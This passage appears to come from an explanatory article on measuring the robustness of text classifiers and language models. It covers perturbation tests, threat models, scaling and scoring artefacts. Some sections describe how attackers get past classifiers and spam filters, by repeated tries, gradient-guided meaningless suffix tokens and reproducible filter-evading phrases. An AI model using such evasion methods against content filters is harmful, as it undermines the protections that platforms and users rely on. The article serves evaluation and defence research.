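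The tests with added phrases also gave less stable results than the ordinary ones, but how much less varied by model. After adjusting for data set size, the standard deviation on the negation test was 2.7 times that on the matched development set for the smaller version of BERT and 16 times for the larger version of XLNet.

Zhou and colleagues traced most of the instability to correlations between items. When one rule produces all the items in a test, a small difference between two trained models can change the answers to many of them at once. The items in an ordinary test set are more varied, so such changes tend to cancel out.

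New training runs could easily change the order of the models in comparisons like the one by Aspillaga and colleagues, in which BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet scored 57.3%, 59.0% and 60.0% with the negation phrase. Choosing the run with the highest accuracy on the ordinary test sets doesn't help much. During training, scores on those sets rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.95, but had little relation to scores on the numerical and word overlap tests.

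### Typical errors and worst-case errors

Suppose that a random edit flips a classifier's prediction 2% of the time. If each try is independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − 0.98ᵏ

| Tries | Chance of at least one error (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 50 | 64 |
| 200 | 98 |

Someone who reports that the edits rarely matter and someone who reports that an attacker usually succeeds could therefore be describing the same classifier.

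Independence is a strong assumption. A 2% failure rate could also come from a classifier that fails under every edit on 2% of the texts and under none on the rest. Fifty tries per text would then succeed on only 2% of the texts. Real classifiers fall between these two cases, so the tester has to try many edits per text to know how quickly the risk grows with the number of tries.

Which number matters depends on whether anyone is looking for errors. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examine this question mainly for image classifiers. They argue that security research should start from a realistic attacker with a goal, some knowledge of the system and a limited set of options.

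Attackers often have more options than researchers assume. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, whether or not it resembles an existing one. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture in obvious ways, because the viewers don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. A spam filter that withstands careful synonym swaps may therefore still be easy to beat.

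An attacker may not need to edit anything. In the *test set attack*, as the researchers call it, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. If a filter misses 1% of spam, a spammer who sends 100 unrelated messages will get one through on average. A defence that reduces accuracy on ordinary texts makes this attack easier, even if it blocks other attacks.

Simple random changes can also work against a strong defence. The researchers tested an image classifier designed to resist attacks that change each pixel by no more than a set amount, and nobody had yet broken its defence within that limit. They drew a line at a random angle across pictures of handwritten digits and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

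If nobody is trying to cause errors, the better measure is how often they occur in real use. A researcher who counts stances in old tweets, for example, needs to know how often ordinary typos or slang mislead the classifier. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected real spelling mistakes in six languages from Wikipedia's edit history and added them to test sets for NLI and two other tasks. The nine language models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points on average, whereas BERT has lost over 70 points under search attacks. The loss in practice would also depend on how many mistakes the incoming texts contain.

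Many systems face a mixture of ordinary users and attackers. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors of the 2018 paper, argues there that it is usually too optimistic to assume no attacker and too pessimistic to assume that every input comes from one. If a is the share of texts that come from attackers:

expected accuracy = (1 − a) × ordinary accuracy + a × accuracy under attack

Suppose classifier A gets 92% of ordinary texts and 20% of attacked texts right, while B gets 90% and 50%. B is the better choice only if attackers send more than about 6% of the texts. In a real comparison of image classifiers, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

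The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which they often aren't. Losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than seeing one advertisement. Goodfellow also points out that for security it matters whether an error is easy to find and repeat. If one odd phrase reliably gets banned posts past a filter, people can copy it thousands of times, even though no ordinary user would ever write it.

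### Successful and failed attacks

One valid edit that causes an error proves that a classifier is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because another attack might succeed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) analyse this asymmetry for paraphrasing attacks in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*.

A failed attack does give some information. If an attack fails on all of n independently chosen texts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate on similar texts is at most:

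1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 texts this is 3.0%, and for 10,000 it is 0.03%. But the limit applies only to the attack that was used. Running a weak attack on 10,000 texts gives a precise measure of how weak that attack is, but doesn't show how well a better attack would do.

A failed search is much better evidence of robustness if every permitted rewrite is close to one of the candidates it tried, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show. The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of ways the text can vary. If each of 20 words in a review can stay as it is or change to one of four synonyms, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions. An attack with 10,000 queries tries about one in every 10 billion of them. For small changes, a search can work with far fewer candidates if it uses the classifier's internals to follow the direction that changes the classifier's answer most.

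In research on image classifiers, failed attacks have often misled people. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work found to be less robust than first reported. They suggest looking out for *hardness inversion*, where a classifier seems to do better against a more powerful attacker. For example, a white-box attack should succeed at least as often as a black-box one under the same constraints, because an attacker with full access to the classifier can always use the black-box method. If the white-box attack does worse, its search has missed some of the classifier's errors.

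A successful attack proves only that the classifier fails on a particular text. Nearly every classifier fails on some text, so finding one does little to distinguish a good classifier from a bad one, unless the text is important or the error is easy to repeat.

### Old failures and newer models

Bowman uses the word *underclaiming* for descriptions that make current systems seem less capable than they are. His main example is Jia and Liang's reading test, where F1 rose from 39 to 69 in two years while later papers kept citing the 2017 result. An award-winning paper by Linzen (2020) cited it to support a general statement about "current deep learning systems". Jia and Liang had tested models older than the pretrained language models that were standard by then.

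A less obvious form of the problem arises because careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which came out in 2018. Readers of the literature therefore tend to compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one small test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of nearly the same design, got 96%.

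Bowman argues that underclaiming does practical harm. A company that can see its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and it may then ignore them when they report a real harm, such as bias against a group of people. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for the effects of more capable systems. These harms don't excuse overclaiming, and Bowman cites a prominent paper that overstated how close machine translation had come to human quality.

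Most of the well-known perturbation results can be misused in the same way. NB dates from 2017 and BERT from 2018, so their scores on the stress tests don't indicate how well a language model from 2026 would do.

### High averages and unreliable answers

A new model with a very high average score can still be unreliable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and all four variants, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

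All five models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they had the ability but did not succeed on every try.

Part of the difference between the two scores is arithmetic. A model that gets each of four questions right 97% of the time will get all four right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴) if its errors are independent. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that the variants were especially confusing. It still matters for some uses. An accuracy of 97% may be plenty for a newsroom that classifies 10,000 comments to estimate public opinion, but a process that needs dozens of correct classifications in a row will often fail.

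The study is only indirect evidence about text classifiers. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so these questions are harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be.

### Many edits on several tasks

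Testing whether a classifier is fragile in general requires many kinds of edit. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used 17, from typos to Singaporean English, on four classification tasks. It tested three fine-tuned models, including BERT, and five prompted models, the newest being GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the edited texts, about 100 for each kind of edit on each task. People then checked that each text was fluent and labelled it without seeing the original label, so the correct label could change with the edit.

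Their score is the share of discordant pairs, so it counts repaired texts as well as broken ones.

One of the tasks was to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. These are some of the results, where a lower number is better:

| Edit | BERT (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.5 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 11.2 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Active to passive | 35.8 | 26.3 | 15.8 | 9.5 | 15.8 |
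| Casual style | 16.0 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Negation | 25.5 | 21.4 | 24.5 | 22.4 | 30.6 |
| Average of all edits | 12.7 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |

GPT-5 handled passive sentences far better than BERT, but it handled negation about as badly. GPT-5's 22.4% on negation has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the negation results don't show which model is best. They do show that GPT-5 still has trouble with negation.

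By contrast, negation had little effect on most models when the task was to find names in a text and classify them as people, places and so on. On this task, replacing names with ones from regions that are probably rare in training data changed the results by 22% to 29%, often for the better. On average over all edits, GPT-5 was the most stable of the eight models with pronouns and the second least stable with names. Fragility is therefore hard to treat as a single property of a model, because it depends so much on the task.

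Some of the instability may come from prediction noise rather than from the edits. On the names task, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 8% and 15% on every edit except the one with unusual names, even when the edit was a trivial change to spelling or punctuation. We would expect this pattern from noise, and a second run on the unedited texts would reveal that noise.

Otmakhova and colleagues also told GPT-5 that someone had changed the text, and how. This is a little like inoculation for a prompted model, but it brought no consistent improvement. GPT-5 is more than a year behind the best models of late 2026, so Bowman's warning applies to these results too.

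### Model size

Larger models are usually more accurate, but they aren't always more robust. Otmakhova and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 100 edited school maths problems for each kind of edit. The table shows the share of problems on which the model switched between right and wrong:

| Edit | 8 billion parameters (%) | 70 billion (%) | 405 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
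| Words replaced by synonyms and the like | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |

They conclude that size helps only with superficial edits. The table supports a narrower conclusion, since the larger models also did better on replaced words and casual style, which are less superficial. Negation is the one clear case where size didn't help. Many of the negated problems have a new correct answer, which the models tended to miss, perhaps because they had memorized the original problem.

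Results from search attacks are less consistent. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned classifiers of many sizes from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and attacked them by adding a few meaningless tokens to the end of each text. One attack used gradients to guide the choice of tokens. On film reviews, it succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model (7.6 million parameters) and less than 20% of the time against the largest (about 12 billion). On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a simple task, comparing the lengths of two words, model size made no difference.

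Accuracy on the unedited spam texts would not have predicted this, because the smallest Pythia model got at least 98% of them right and the largest got at least 99%.

The success rate also rose smoothly with the amount of computation the attacker used. Training on attacked texts made the classifiers more robust, but when attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained at every model size Howe and colleagues studied. The attacker's advantage was smaller with larger models, and if that trend continues, defenders could eventually have the advantage.

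### Errors that come from the scoring

With a prompted model, the tester needs a rule for turning its output into a label, and the rule can introduce errors that the model didn't make. If an edited tweet leads a model to answer "The author opposes the policy" instead of "against", a program that looks for the exact word will count an error.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that such scoring explained why language models seem sensitive to the wording of prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they used a common scoring method that compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. The accuracy of Gemma-2, a small model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they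 instead used another language model to mark the written answers right or wrong, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

The choice of scoring method also affected comparisons between models. The rankings of four open models under different instructions had an average correlation of only 0.30 using the probability method, compared with 0.92 using the language model as judge. But a judge isn't always necessary. On a set of maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent formulas gave equally stable results.

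Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. This fits their averages better than the individual answers. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and the model was right under all 12 versions of the instructions, or wrong under all 12, on only 73% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. The models always chose their most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Average accuracy stayed stable because changing the instructions made some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right.

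The 73% is also less alarming than it looks. If each version changed the result on 2.6% of questions, independently of the others, about 27% of questions would change at least once in 12 versions. Rewording a prompt can therefore have a small typical effect even when a search through many wordings would often find one that fails. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes such a result by Cao and colleagues. Even strong open models did much worse with the least favourable of several equivalent prompts, and it was often impossible to predict which prompt that would be.

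These studies vary the instructions, whereas a perturbation test keeps them fixed and edits the text. Scoring can distort a perturbation test only if the edit changes the form of the model's answers. The tester can check for this by counting the answers that match none of the labels, separately for original and edited texts. If 5 of 1,000 original texts and 45 of their edited versions produced such answers, up to 4 percentage points of the drop could come from the scoring program.
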